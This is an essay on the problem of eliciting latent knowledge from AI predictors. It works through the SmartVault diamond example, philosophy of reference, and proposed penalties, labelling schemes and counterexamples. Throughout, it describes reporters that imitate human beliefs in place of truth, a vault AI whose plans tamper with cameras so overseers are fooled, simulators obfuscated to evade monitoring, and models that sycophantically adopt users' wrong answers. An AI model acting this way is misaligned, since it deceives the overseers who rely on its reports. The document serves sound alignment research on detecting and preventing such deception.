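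Devitt also held that a name usually has many groundings, which are uses of the name in direct contact with the thing, so a single mistaken one does little harm. In 540 of the original thousand scenes, the labeller believed that the diamond was there, and in 490 of those it was. Repetition is therefore a good reason to say that "diamond" doesn't refer to pictures of diamonds. But the belief was present in all 540 scenes, so repetition can't rule out the belief as what the word refers to.

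### The regress of clarifications

To settle the matter, a developer might tell the machine, "I meant the diamond, not my belief about it." Another person would understand this at once, but a machine that applies the rule receives it as another human answer with its own causal chain, and has to determine what "diamond", "belief" and "meant" refer to.

Suppose the reporter is a human simulator. People accept the developer's clarification, so the reporter answers "yes" to it. It also answers "yes" to "labellers are sometimes wrong", "a picture of a diamond is not a diamond", and even "if a picture covers the lens, the diamond may be gone". When a picture does cover the lens, the reporter still says that the diamond is there, because a person who saw the footage would think that nothing covered the lens. Further clarifications can't exclude this reporter, because people accept those too.

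Putnam made a similar move against causal theories in *Models and Reality* (1980). He argued that even a theory that fits every observation leaves the reference of its words open. For example, suppose a vault contains a diamond and a lamp. Let "diamond" name the lamp and "lamp" name the diamond, and let "is on the pedestal" apply to each of them whenever the other one is on the pedestal. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is then true in exactly the same situations as before, although its subject is now the lamp. A causal theorist may object that people use the word "diamond" because of diamonds. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. It adds sentences about causes and reference, and someone can reinterpret "cause" and "refer" along with everything else.

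The swap would do no harm in a reporter, because it never changes an answer. An interpretation is harmful if it agrees with the intended one on the labelled scenes but differs from it elsewhere. Alignment researchers have observed that such interpretations are easy to find if training requires only that answers be true under some interpretation. Logicians call this truth in a model, where a model assigns referents to words. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, and logicians know how to construct one.

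A reporter could therefore work out what a labeller would say about a scene and then choose referents that make it true. In the covered-lens scene, it could let "diamond" refer to the predictor's variable for the picture. Its answers would all be true under its own interpretation, so it would be honest in that thin sense, but they would be the same as the human simulator's. Requiring answers to be true under some interpretation therefore doesn't distinguish this reporter from the human simulator.

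Developers could require each word to keep the same referent in every scene, which would rule out referents chosen afresh each time. They could also require a causal connection, which would rule out the lamp, as long as nobody's answers depend on it. B meets both requirements, because "what a labeller would take for a diamond" is one variable across all the scenes and it causes the labels. The causal rule therefore works well against arbitrary reinterpretations like those Putnam described, but not against B.

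### Where a theorist can stop and a machine cannot

David Lewis answered Putnam in 1984, and Devitt gave a similar reply. According to Lewis, a causal theorist requires an interpretation to match words with their causes, rather than to make the sentence "words refer to their causes" true. An interpretation that doesn't match them is wrong however many sentences it makes true.

Someone who thinks that intentions fix reference can say the same. A labeller's intention can fix reference without anyone interpreting it, just as a key can open a lock without anyone describing its shape. The regress begins only if each intention needs a further statement to specify what it is about, and the theorist can deny that. The theorist still has to explain what makes the intention concern the diamond, which is the distality problem again, but the labeller can refer to the diamond without that explanation.

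A theorist can be content that some fact about labellers fixes what they mean, but a machine that applies the rule has to find that fact and use it to return a variable. Woodward draws a similar distinction between claiming that an explanation exists in principle and producing one. Even if the behaviour of the stock market follows from fundamental physics, nobody has explained it until they have shown how it follows.

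The calculation could include the labeller's intention as data, since a predictor that models people well may have a variable for what a labeller intends. The machine would then have to work out what that intention is about, which is the same problem again. The labeller's behaviour offers some evidence. On learning of the theft, a labeller who meant to report on the diamond will withdraw the "yes", whereas one who meant to report a belief can say that the answer was true. But a later belief causes the withdrawal, so a reporter could fit this evidence by reporting what the labeller would believe after an investigation. It would make fewer mistakes than a reporter of the labeller's original belief, but would still be wrong whenever the investigation reached the wrong conclusion.

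Developers could instead build the intention into the procedure by restricting the search to variables that describe physical objects outside people's heads. The machine would follow this restriction without interpreting any sentence about it, much as Lewis's causal constraint applies whether or not anybody states it. Children may rely on a similar restriction. A child who hears "dog" while a parent points could attach the word to the dog's tail or to the parent's opinion, but the psychologist Ellen Markman has proposed that children start by assuming that a new word names a whole object.

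So the regress stops a machine that has only labels and explanations of labels, but it does not necessarily stop one whose designers have built the intention into the search. To build it in, the designers have to tell which of the predictor's unnamed variables describe the vault and which describe what people think about it.

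## Barring variables that come too late in the causal chain

If the search selects the belief B because it comes later in the causal chain than the fact F, a developer could bar the search from returning any variable that comes after F. On the chain F → O → B → A, this would exclude the observation O and everything after it, leaving only F and its causes. The impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved doesn't rule out this restriction, because the theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour and the restriction applies to the inside of the predictor.

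### A ban on routes through the labeller

Arbital describes a hypothetical learning algorithm that builds its causal model in a predictable way, so its designers know which part describes the object on the pedestal, which describes User2 and which describes the force on the button. They program the algorithm to look for a simple, direct relation between the object and the recorded button presses. The relation must not pass through the part for User2 or the part for the button, because those parts are too complicated or too far downstream.

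The algorithm still scores concepts by how well they separate presses from non-presses, but it considers only the concepts that the ban allows. "Strawberry" should then score highest, since the ban excludes its strongest rivals, "what User2 takes for a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". In the thousand vault scenes, the diamond's presence predicted 93% of the answers and the labeller's belief predicted 99%. A developer who imposes the ban deliberately gives up those six percentage points of accuracy, because they come from predicting the labeller's mistakes.

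However, any permitted concept that recovers some of the six points will score better than F. Arbital calls this a Nearest Unblocked problem: an AI denied its best solution may find the closest one that nobody has forbidden. The ban might hold throughout training and fail later, when the AI is capable enough to find a way around it.

### How a property of the object can contain the labeller

A definition can get around the ban by using very complicated properties of the object itself. Suppose an object counts as a strawberry if its shape, colour and gloss would have a certain effect on eyes and a brain like User2's. The definition could list the required shapes and colours without mentioning User2, but it would contain an implicit model of her psychology, and a realistic plastic strawberry would satisfy the definition.

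The vault shows why this is hard to prevent. Let s be the complete physical state of the vault, including the camera and anything in front of it. The camera turns s into footage, o(s), and the labeller turns the footage into a belief, b(o(s)). We can combine the two steps into one function:

g(s) = b(o(s))

The variable g is a property of the vault that holds whenever the vault is in a state that would produce convincing footage of a diamond. If the labeller always reacts to the same footage in the same way, g has the same value as the human-belief variable B in every scene, so it shares as much information with the labels as B does. If the labeller's attention sometimes lapses at random, g doesn't account for the lapses, but it still accounts for every mistake that is regular enough to predict.

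A developer could exclude g by banning all properties built out of simpler ones, but that would also exclude F, because "the diamond is in the vault" is built out of facts about many points in space. Both F and g are facts about the vault, and both affect the labels through the camera, so their position in the chain doesn't distinguish them. Restricting the search to what is on the pedestal would help a little. It would rule out concepts that depend on a picture in front of the lens, but the search could still return a concept that covers both diamonds and good glass copies.

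### Keeping the labeller out of the concept

Arbital doesn't consider the problem hopeless. One suggestion is that an algorithm might recognise when the object's part of the model starts to contain predicates that belong in User2's part. This would require a test of where a predicate belongs. Teaching User2 to spot plastic fruit and checking whether the predicate's verdicts change wouldn't work, because the predicate encodes her old habits as fixed shapes and colours. Checking whether the predicate repeats her mistakes would work better, at least for fakes that the designers made themselves, but it would miss a predicate that goes wrong only on fakes too good for the designers to recognise.

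Strong regularisation rules might instead keep all inference about User2 in the part of the model that represents her. An algorithm that penalises longer descriptions already has some reason to do this, since a second copy of her psychology inside the strawberry concept would be redundant. The strawberry concept would then represent what is on the pedestal, User2's part of the model would represent how she reacts to it, and together they would explain the labels. This seems more promising than a ban, because the strawberry concept would no longer have to account for her errors.

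The work can be divided in more than one way. In the vault example, the first part could contain "there is a diamond" and the second "the labeller says yes to diamonds and convincing pictures". Or the first could contain "there is a diamond or a convincing picture" and the second "the labeller says yes to whatever the first part describes". The two models predict the same labels and may be about equally long, so selecting the first model requires a criterion other than fit to the labels.

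A third suggestion is to cap the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough. If "diamond" takes 500 bits to define and a description of the labeller takes 10,000, a cap of 1,000 bits allows F and excludes g. The designers would have to impose the cap after the AI understands diamonds but before it understands people. They would also have to count the whole description of the labeller towards g's complexity, even if the predictor already contains one that g could point to. And F would have to be shorter than g, which it might not be if the predictor represents the diamond as billions of separate points. Even then, a cap wouldn't exclude simple concepts based on appearance, such as "red, shiny and covered in seeds", which plastic strawberries satisfy.

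Finally, the AI's causal model might be too coarse to encode human beliefs. Suppose the part of the model that represents the object could take only eight values, such as "strawberry", "plastic strawberry" and "scarf". Every possible concept would be a subset of these values, and there are only 2⁸ = 256 subsets, far too few to encode anybody's psychology. One of them is "strawberry or plastic strawberry", but a designer who inspected that concept would notice the plastic strawberry. The method therefore requires a model that is both coarse and readable, and a predictor good enough to run the SmartVault may not be either.

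Arbital also lists one approach that would limit the damage from a bad concept and another that would ask people about it. Under the first, conservatism, the AI pursues its goal in ways as similar as possible to the examples people approved. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, the AI buys the same brand there, so it never makes plastic strawberries, even if its concept would allow them. This requires a measure of similarity that covers how an object was obtained as well as how it looks. Conservatism is also of little use to a reporter, which has to answer questions about plans unlike any that people have labelled.

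Under ambiguity identification, the AI asks whether people meant strawberries or things that make people think of strawberries. It has to describe the alternatives in words, because testing them with real objects always favours the downstream concept. But it then has to interpret the reply, which leads back to the regress in which each clarification needs another.

Researchers can begin testing these ideas without an advanced AI. Arbital proposes a toy model with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and an AI that can press the labelling button itself. The test phase would add new regularities in User2's behaviour and new ways to reach the button, to imitate an AI that gains abilities after training. A method would pass if the AI's concept was still based on the compact properties of the strawberry.

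### A price for reading late variables

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising the reporter for using late variables instead of banning them. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so a reporter that depends on the footage is suspicious, since a direct translator could use the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. Their proposal lets the reporter choose which variables to read and penalises it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is like attaching an output to every layer of a neural network and preferring the earliest one that works.

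By itself, this penalty would encourage the reporter to read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the predictor's computation. So they also penalize the reporter's computation. Their pseudocode replaces the two penalties with one. The reporter receives the actions, the first part of the video and the random numbers from which the predictor generates a possible course of events, and the penalty covers everything the reporter computes from them.

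To see why F should win, suppose that a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and that the screen rips much later. If the predictor simulates events in order, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the simulation reaches the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the end of the video, because what a human will believe depends on whether the screen rips, so it needs more computation in scenes like this one.

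### The competent robber

A human simulator can sometimes answer before the predictor has computed what the human will believe. If each further variable takes a lot of computation, the reporter that uses the least starts at the beginning of the predictor's computation and looks for any argument that determines the answer. The argument might come from a fast, rough simulation that is only sometimes confident. An honest reporter stops when it has an argument about the diamond, but a reporter can use less computation by stopping when it can show that either the diamond will be in the room or the human will believe it is. The two reporters give the same answers in training, where people's beliefs are correct.

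In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a robber who wants the diamond first rigs the camera so that its footage will show the diamond in place whatever happens. The robber is skilled enough that nobody will ever notice the tampering, and steals the diamond only if the theft will stay hidden.

| Point reached in the simulation | Is the diamond's fate settled? | Is the human's belief settled? |
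|---|---|---|
| Before the tampering | no | no |
| After the tampering, before the theft | no | yes: "present" |
| After the theft | yes: absent | yes: "present" |

The reporter with the smaller penalty stops at the second row and answers "yes". The direct translator has to continue to the third row before it can answer "no", so it gets the larger penalty even though its answer is right. The SmartVault's AI could create the same situation itself, since a plan that includes this kind of tampering makes the reporter say that the diamond is safe.

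Training can produce this reporter even if no training scene includes successful tampering. The shortcut only has to save computation in some ordinary scenes, such as those where a rough simulation shows early on that the footage will look normal. Suppose a complete simulation takes 1,000 units of computation, the shortcut works after 300 units in one scene in ten, and looking for it takes 5 units every time. The average saving is 0.1 × 700 − 5 = 65 units per scene. If the shortcut never worked in training, looking for it would waste computation and the penalty would favour the honest reporter. But developers would have to know of every such shortcut to choose scenes where none of them works.

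The example works because a predictor doesn't have to compute variables in causal order. Someone who sees that a clock has stopped knows what it will show at noon, although a clock's reading normally depends on the time. In the vault, the rigged camera shows the same footage whatever happens to the diamond, so the predictor can compute B without F. The causal order isn't simple here either. The robber goes ahead expecting that the owner won't find out, so the robber's forecast of the owner's belief is one of the causes of the theft.

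Something similar happens in language models. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave three models multiple-choice science questions, sometimes adding a user's opinion in favour of a wrong answer. They used questions where the opinion changed the model's answer from right to wrong. They then copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from a run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12.

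In a comparison run with no opinion in the prompt, the letters of two answers were swapped, and copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion therefore influences the model several layers before it settles on an answer, so a rule that favoured early layers could find the opinion first. However, the prompt in this experiment stated the opinion outright, whereas a vault predictor would have to work out what a labeller will believe.

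### Reading less of the predictor

Several entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest restricted how much of the predictor a reporter could use. Some penalised the reporter for the number of variables it read. Others trained a second model to reconstruct the footage from those variables and penalised the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. The competent robber is a problem for both methods if the reporter can choose different variables in each scene, because determining what a human will believe sometimes takes less information than determining what is true.

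Fixing the variables for each question in advance might not work, because a predictor could store its knowledge as a list of sentences in some internal language, ordered by when it worked each one out. No fixed set of positions would then reliably contain the fact about the diamond.

Another option is to give the reporter a random selection of variables, hoping that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular variables, simulation needs 10 others, and the reporter receives each variable with probability p. All 1,000 are present with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 37% when p is 0.999. The 10 variables for simulation are then all present 99% of the time, so almost every selection that allows translation also allows simulation.

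Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state so that it no longer revealed the footage but could still be used to answer many questions. The Alignment Research Center replies that the best compression might itself use a human simulator. The compressor would work out how likely each possible set of answers would seem to a person, then use the shortest code for that distribution. Such a code discards everything that means nothing to people and reproduces their mistakes. The most obvious way to compute the code requires listing every possible world, which might not be feasible. The center expects the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

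One entry proposed a test of the reporter's causal position. Developers pick a supposition, such as that the diamond is gone, and find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say it is true. They then rerun the later computation and check whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. A dishonest reporter could pass by treating one fixed part of the predictor as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If the signal has changed, the reporter decodes a supposition from the change and answers as a human would if asked to suppose it. Changing the signal can require a much smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model, so the search would find it first.

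### Reporters that know nothing about minds

Mind-blindness penalises the reporter for modelling people, regardless of when the predictor computes anything. In one version that the Alignment Research Center reviewed, a second model tries to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and the reporter is penalised if the second model succeeds. Another version measures how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well. The direct translator should receive a smaller penalty than the human simulator, because it only restates facts about the vault in human terms, while the simulator has to reason as a person would.

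The result depends on which behaviour the second model predicts. If it predicts ordinary labels, the honest reporter is penalised too, because those labels can be predicted well from the fact alone. The center therefore suggests using questions that people are uncertain about, which are not in the training data, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

Even so, a scrambled simulator would avoid the penalty. In the extreme case, the simulator is scrambled with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that hides how a program works without changing what it does. The second model could then use only the simulator's answers. Many researchers think such a method is possible.

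Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a broader restriction, under which an AI may not model any mind in more detail than an approved class of models allows. An AI that knew so little about User2's mind couldn't form the concept of what she takes for a strawberry, even under another description. The page calls the restriction very severe, and a commenter doubts that people would accept such a loss of ability for the sake of safety. A vault predictor that couldn't model robbers would forecast robberies badly. Restricting only the reporter would avoid this, but the reporter shares much of its computation with the predictor. A restricted reporter also couldn't answer some reasonable questions, such as whether a guard knows the code to the vault.

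### Finding the human and the observation

To place a barrier, its designers need to know which parts of the predictor represent people and what they see. According to Arbital, a behaviorist genie would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that people partly affect. People partly affect almost everything in a vault. Guards decide when the door opens, and a robber's plans determine where the diamond ends up. A barrier that excluded whatever depends on human thought would therefore exclude F.

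The observation seems easier to find, because the forecast footage is the predictor's output. But the predictor might compute a rough summary of what the camera will show long before it produces an image, and a human simulator could use that summary. Penalising every variable that helps to reconstruct the footage would penalise the summary, but also F, because in ordinary scenes the diamond's position gives a good deal of information about what the camera shows.

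Christiano and colleagues are not very worried about the case where one neuron represents the answer. Developers might pick a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond" by mistake, but they could perhaps rule it out by examining its relations to other neurons. The problem is harder when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's state, because a reporter can then more or less invent the structure people are looking for. This difficulty doesn't arise in Friedl and colleagues' diagrams, where all the variables are shared and one could bar the evaluator just by naming its node.

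### Where to stop

Even if the designers find the human and the observation, a rule of simply choosing earlier variables would select the farm the strawberry came from, or something even earlier, instead of the strawberry.

Combining a ban with a search for the best fit avoids this. The strawberry screens off the farm from the label, so by the data processing inequality it shares at least as much information with the label as the farm does. The inequality that favoured B over F now favours F over its own causes, but it also favours anything between F and the point where the ban begins. If the ban begins at the camera's footage, the search can still return the pattern of light entering the lens, which a good picture can reproduce. The designers therefore have to start the ban immediately after F, and that point may be different for another question.

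Another option is to take the earliest variable that fits almost as well as the best one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a rule of this kind on models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer. Early layers contained little signal, and probes on middle layers generalised better than probes on late ones. Their rule selects the earliest layer l for which

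AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random true example than to a random false one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88.

Depth is an uncertain guide, however. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a paper on models that defer to a user's opinion, places the shift towards the user's wrong answer at around layer 19 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but finds no strong preference for the correct answer in the layers before it. A cut-off that works in a small model may also fail in a larger one. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) measured an excess signal in the middle layers that fell from 127% in a model with 2 billion parameters to zero in one with 70 billion.

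We can apply the same rule to the label chain, using each variable to predict the answers in the original thousand scenes. The belief scores 0.99, which sets the threshold at about 0.965. The fact scores 0.93, so the rule rejects it and returns a later variable. The tolerance must be wide enough to cover the labellers' mistakes but narrow enough to exclude the farm.

More data can help rule out the farm. Developers can put a home-grown strawberry on the pedestal, or a potato from the strawberry farm, and people will label both correctly. Each such scene lowers the farm's score without lowering the strawberry's. Developers can't lower the belief's score in the same way, because when people are wrong about what is on the pedestal, their labels normally match what they believe.

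## Adding labels that reach the fact by other routes

The labeller's belief fits the labels so well because each label depends on the fact only through that belief. Labels that depended on the fact by another route would contain different mistakes. The discovery of Neptune shows why this could help. In 1846, after Le Verrier had inferred that the planet existed, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Friedl and colleagues represent the telescope as a new arrow into Galle's decision. The planet affected both Le Verrier's calculation and what Galle saw, but the tables for Uranus affected only the calculation. An error in them could have misled Le Verrier, but it couldn't have made Galle see a planet through his telescope.

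Developers could therefore collect labels by several routes and allow the search to return only a variable that helps to cause all of them.

### Triangulation and constancy

The philosopher Donald Davidson used a similar idea to work out which of its many causes a thought is about. His mentor, W. V. O. Quine, interpreted speakers by what stimulated their senses, while Davidson preferred the objects that did the stimulating. James, in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, argues that this dispute led Davidson to the idea of triangulation. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* explains that two people who talk about something nearby respond to it in roughly the same way, and also respond to each other's responses. If we trace the causes of each person's response, the two lines meet at the object they are talking about. They can't meet at a pattern of stimulation on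 the retina, because each person has a separate one. Davidson compared triangulation to teaching a word by pointing, but in a passage James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*, he insisted that it gives the word its content and doesn't just pass on a meaning the word already had.

Davidson also imagined a man bolted to the earth, who knows only that an object lies somewhere along a line from him. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) explains that Davidson used this comparison to argue that only communication gives a thinker the concept of objective truth. But the comparison also fits a single label chain, because the fact, the footage and the belief all lie on one line, and nothing in the label shows how far along it to stop. Ludwig concludes that looking for a common cause gives "minimal help" in fixing what people mean, partly because two people watching the same television share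 the screen as well as whatever is happening in the studio.

Fred Dretske looked for several routes to the same fact within one animal. When a bell rings, the sound reaches us through our eardrums, yet we hear the bell and not the eardrums. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes his 1981 explanation, which relies on perceptual constancy. A tennis ball seems to stay about the same size as it comes towards you, although its image on the retina grows. The experience stays the same while the nearby causes change, so Dretske concluded that the experience represents the ball.

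Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, sets out a more general argument that Dretske gave in 1986. If a bacterium finds north with a single internal magnet, we have no principled way to say whether the magnet's state is about north or about something nearer. But if an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same internal state, that state isn't about the sight or the sound in particular. The snake seems to be the only non-arbitrary candidate for what the state is about.

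But the state might be about "the sight or the sound of a snake". Dretske replied that some animals keep learning new signs. A kangaroo rat might come to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, so no fixed list of signs would give the state a lasting meaning. Peter Schulte proposed instead that the state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes and, if several remain, the most immediate of those. On this view, if some insects turn red after eating potassium, a toad that snaps at them represents something red and not something rich in potassium. Garson thinks the ban on disjunctions is ad hoc, but Schulte defends it in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

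With one labeller, constancy doesn't exclude the belief, because all the different kinds of footage act through it. With three labellers, no single belief causes all the labels. "Labeller 1, 2 or 3 believes it" is a disjunction like the sight or sound of a snake, and it becomes out of date as soon as a fourth labeller joins. "Whatever the labelling process concludes" never goes out of date, however, and it isn't a list. It becomes a serious rival if developers combine the answers into one label, for example by a vote. The chain is then

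F → (B₁, B₂, B₃) → V → A

where V is the verdict. Every path to the label passes through V, so V predicts the label at least as well as the fact does, for the same reason that B did. To avoid this, developers have to keep the labels separate:

F → B₁ → A₁

F → B₂ → A₂

F → B₃ → A₃

### Three labellers who never see the truth

Suppose the diamond is present in half the scenes, and three labellers check the vault by different means. Each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and they type what they believe. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

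Even here, mutual information alone would not select the fact. The three labels together share about 0.86 bits with the fact, but 1 bit with labeller 1's belief, which determines the first label. Only the new requirement excludes this belief, because it has no effect on the other two labels. The list of all three beliefs shares even more with the labels, about 2.27 bits. Developers would have to exclude that list too, perhaps by rejecting any variable made of parts that each affect only some of the labels.

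The search can find a shared cause without anyone knowing the truth. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of doctors who assess the same patients, when the patients' true condition is unknown. It uses a latent-class model, which assumes that each case belongs to a hidden class and that the labels are independent within each class. The method starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority answer, and estimates how often each labeller departs from it. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

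In our example we can do the calculation by hand. Let a₁ be labeller 1's accuracy and let r₁ = 2a₁ − 1, so that r₁ is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If errors are independent and equally likely in each direction, labellers 1 and 2 agree in a proportion (1 + r₁r₂)/2 of scenes. Here each pair agrees 82% of the time, so each product is 0.64, and

r₁² = (r₁r₂)(r₁r₃) / (r₂r₃) = 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.64

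This gives r₁ = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%, which is correct. It also allows r₁ = −0.8, in which case all three labellers are wrong 90% of the time, so the developers have to assume that people are usually right. They also need the third labeller, because two would give them one equation with two unknowns.

The labellers don't have to be equally good. A careful labeller and a careless one can both be talking about the diamond, although the careful one tracks it better. Artiga and Sebastián point out that theories can't accommodate this if they allow only the state that tracks a thing best to represent it. For example, if you see and hear an object pass behind a screen, your visual and auditory systems may both represent its path, even if one tracks it better.

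### Three labellers and one camera

Now suppose all three labellers watch the same camera. In 5% of scenes a robber has made it show the opposite of the truth. Each labeller is still right 90% of the time about what the camera shows, and their errors in reading it are still independent. The chains now divide at the image:

F → O → (B₁, B₂, B₃) → (A₁, A₂, A₃)

| How often the answer about the diamond is right | One labeller | Majority of three |
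|---|---|---|
| Camera shows the truth | 90% | 97.2% |
| Camera shows the opposite | 10% | 2.8% |
| All scenes | 86% | 92.5% |

The labellers still agree with each other 82% of the time, so the calculation still gives an accuracy of 90%, which is their accuracy about the image. Their accuracy about the diamond is 86%, and the difference can't be detected from the labels. Voting improves accuracy overall but lowers it in the scenes with tampering, where a single labeller is right only by a lucky mistake and voting removes most of those mistakes. The majority vote of a thousand labellers would be right in almost exactly 95% of scenes and wrong in practically every scene where the robber had changed the picture.

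The general result follows from the data processing inequality. Let C be the latest variable that all the chains share before they divide. Treating the labels together as one variable, we have the chain F → C → (A₁, …, Aₖ), and so

I(C; A₁, …, Aₖ) ≥ I(F; A₁, …, Aₖ)

If the search may return only variables on every chain, it will therefore return C or a variable that ties with it. C is the fact if the chains divide at the fact. If they divide later, C is the image or whatever else they still share. The chains could also divide before the fact. If one labeller never inspects the vault and relies on a record of the diamond's delivery, the diamond's presence in the vault isn't on that labeller's chain, so the search returns the delivery.

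A shared source of error doesn't have to lie on the original chain. Three separate cameras might lose power together and freeze on old pictures of the diamond. The search can build variables out of others, so it could return "the diamond is there or the power is off", which affects every label and predicts the labels better than the fact does. Shared habits of thought have the same effect. If three people look at a glass copy from different angles and all take it for a diamond, no single belief caused all three answers, but "the vault contains something that people take for a diamond" affected them all. This is again a property of the vault defined partly by the labellers' psychology, and adding people who think alike doesn't exclude it.

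So the claim that this method reaches the fact only if no source of error is shared seems right for a search that is told which variables cause which labels. A latent-class model is fitted only to the labels, and it can be wrong even when the chains divide at the fact. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 watch one camera and labeller 3 watches another, and each camera independently shows the opposite of the truth in 5% of scenes. Labellers 1 and 2 agree 82% of the time, and each agrees with labeller 3 about 76% of the time. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 90% for labellers 1 and 2 and 82% for labeller 3, although each of the three is right about the diamond 86% of the time.

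The hidden class here is what the shared camera shows. Given that image, the three labels are independent. Given only the fact, labellers 1 and 2 are more likely to be wrong together, because they share a camera. The image had no influence on labeller 3. We can't learn this from the label statistics alone, but we could from the predictor's causal model, which is a reason to look for the common cause there.

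A fourth labeller would also help. With three labellers, a two-class model has seven adjustable numbers: two error rates for each person and the frequency of diamonds. The eight possible patterns of answers have only seven independent frequencies, so the model can fit nearly any data that real labellers would produce. With four labellers, it has nine numbers to fit fifteen frequencies. If two people watched each camera, no single hidden class would account for the extra agreement within both pairs, and the developers could see that something was wrong. If all four watched the same camera, the model would fit perfectly and the developers would see no sign of a problem.

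### More sensors

The most obvious way to add a route is to install another sensor. With separate labellers for each, the chains are

F → O₁ → B₁ → A₁

F → O₂ → B₂ → A₂

Adding labeller 2's answers rules out a reporter that simulates somebody watching camera 1, because that reporter gets those answers wrong whenever only camera 1 has failed. It does not rule out a reporter that simulates somebody watching every camera. If the cameras were never all wrong at once in training, "the diamond is there" and "the cameras together show a diamond" fit the labels equally well, and the choice between them again depends on which is shorter or faster to compute.

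Assuming that labels fail independently overstates the safety of adding more, because the SmartVault's AI picks plans by the answers they lead to. If three cameras each fail independently in 5% of scenes, all three fail together in only one scene in 8,000. But if any plan fools all three, the search for plans may well find it, and the cameras will then fail together. Researchers have built benchmarks around this kind of tampering.

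Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, including cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on this because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat it. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. A new sensor may not add a useful label. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator both a camera feed and laser measurements of distance. The operator receives all the laser data but can't interpret it, so the data gives the AI a better idea of what is there without giving the developers a second opinion.

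Some contest entries sought independent evidence by training several reporters on different data and keeping those that agreed. The Alignment Research Center replies that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with each other, and an occasional direct translator will look faulty because it disagrees with them.

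### A stronger process that corrects a weaker one

Christiano proposed using two labelling processes of different quality. In the simple process, a person says what they think happened. In the complex process, people collect far more evidence, such as extra footage, other people's answers and records from computers, and work out the answer with help from AI systems. Most of the training examples are ones where the simple process gets the answer right. The developers then add perhaps a tenth as many in which the complex process has caught the simple one making a mistake. With E for the extra evidence and B* for the conclusion people draw from everything, the chains are

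F → O → B → A

F → (O, E) → B* → A*

The added examples rule out a reporter that simulates the simple process, but not one that simulates the complex process, because that reporter gives the right label in every example. It is still an evaluation simulator, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes also applies to the complex process.

Christiano hoped to rule out this remaining model by its length. In his illustration, all the reporters use the same model of the world. Beyond that shared model, predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex one takes 2,000, and answering honestly takes 10,000, because an honest model has to contain the meanings of words. The honest model is 8,000 bits longer than the one that predicts the complex process, so it would lose on length alone. Christiano therefore looked for a way to offset the extra length.

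He proposed having the model give two answers to every question, one honest and one predicting the simple process, and requiring them to agree wherever the simple process is right. Most conceivable people would use words differently from the honest answers, so once the model contains the meanings of words, this requirement rules out most possible descriptions of people, and the model's description of them needs fewer bits. If this saves the full 10,000 bits, the pair of answers takes 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits, which makes the honest model 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator of the complex process.

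That depends on the saving being available only to the honest model. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on further work with Christiano, describes several ways this condition might fail. A dishonest model could require its description of the world to be consistent, and so save bits on the whole world. The honest model can add the same requirement, but if its two requirements rule out some of the same descriptions, their savings overlap and may no longer offset the bits needed to specify the word meanings.

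A revised version checks agreement on all possible inputs, but only for questions that people should be able to understand. A model can then easily meet the requirement by describing people who understand nothing. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to that version.

Developers could keep improving the complex process instead of trying to exclude the reporter that simulates it. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help people do science and so understand tricks no unaided person could follow. This defeats a reporter limited to today's human concepts. The reporter that survives makes the best inferences it can using the best understanding people could reach with that help and roughly the resources needed to train the vault's AI.

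That understanding may fall short of the AI's, because finding a pattern through training can take fewer resources than explaining it. The authors suggest that training a system to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute than training one only to predict the shape. If the vault's AI tampers with a camera using a pattern that nobody has explained, the complex process will miss it.

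Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if no scientist would have arrived at it. Such a model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which case people who used it could predict the footage extremely well but would no longer know how to label it.

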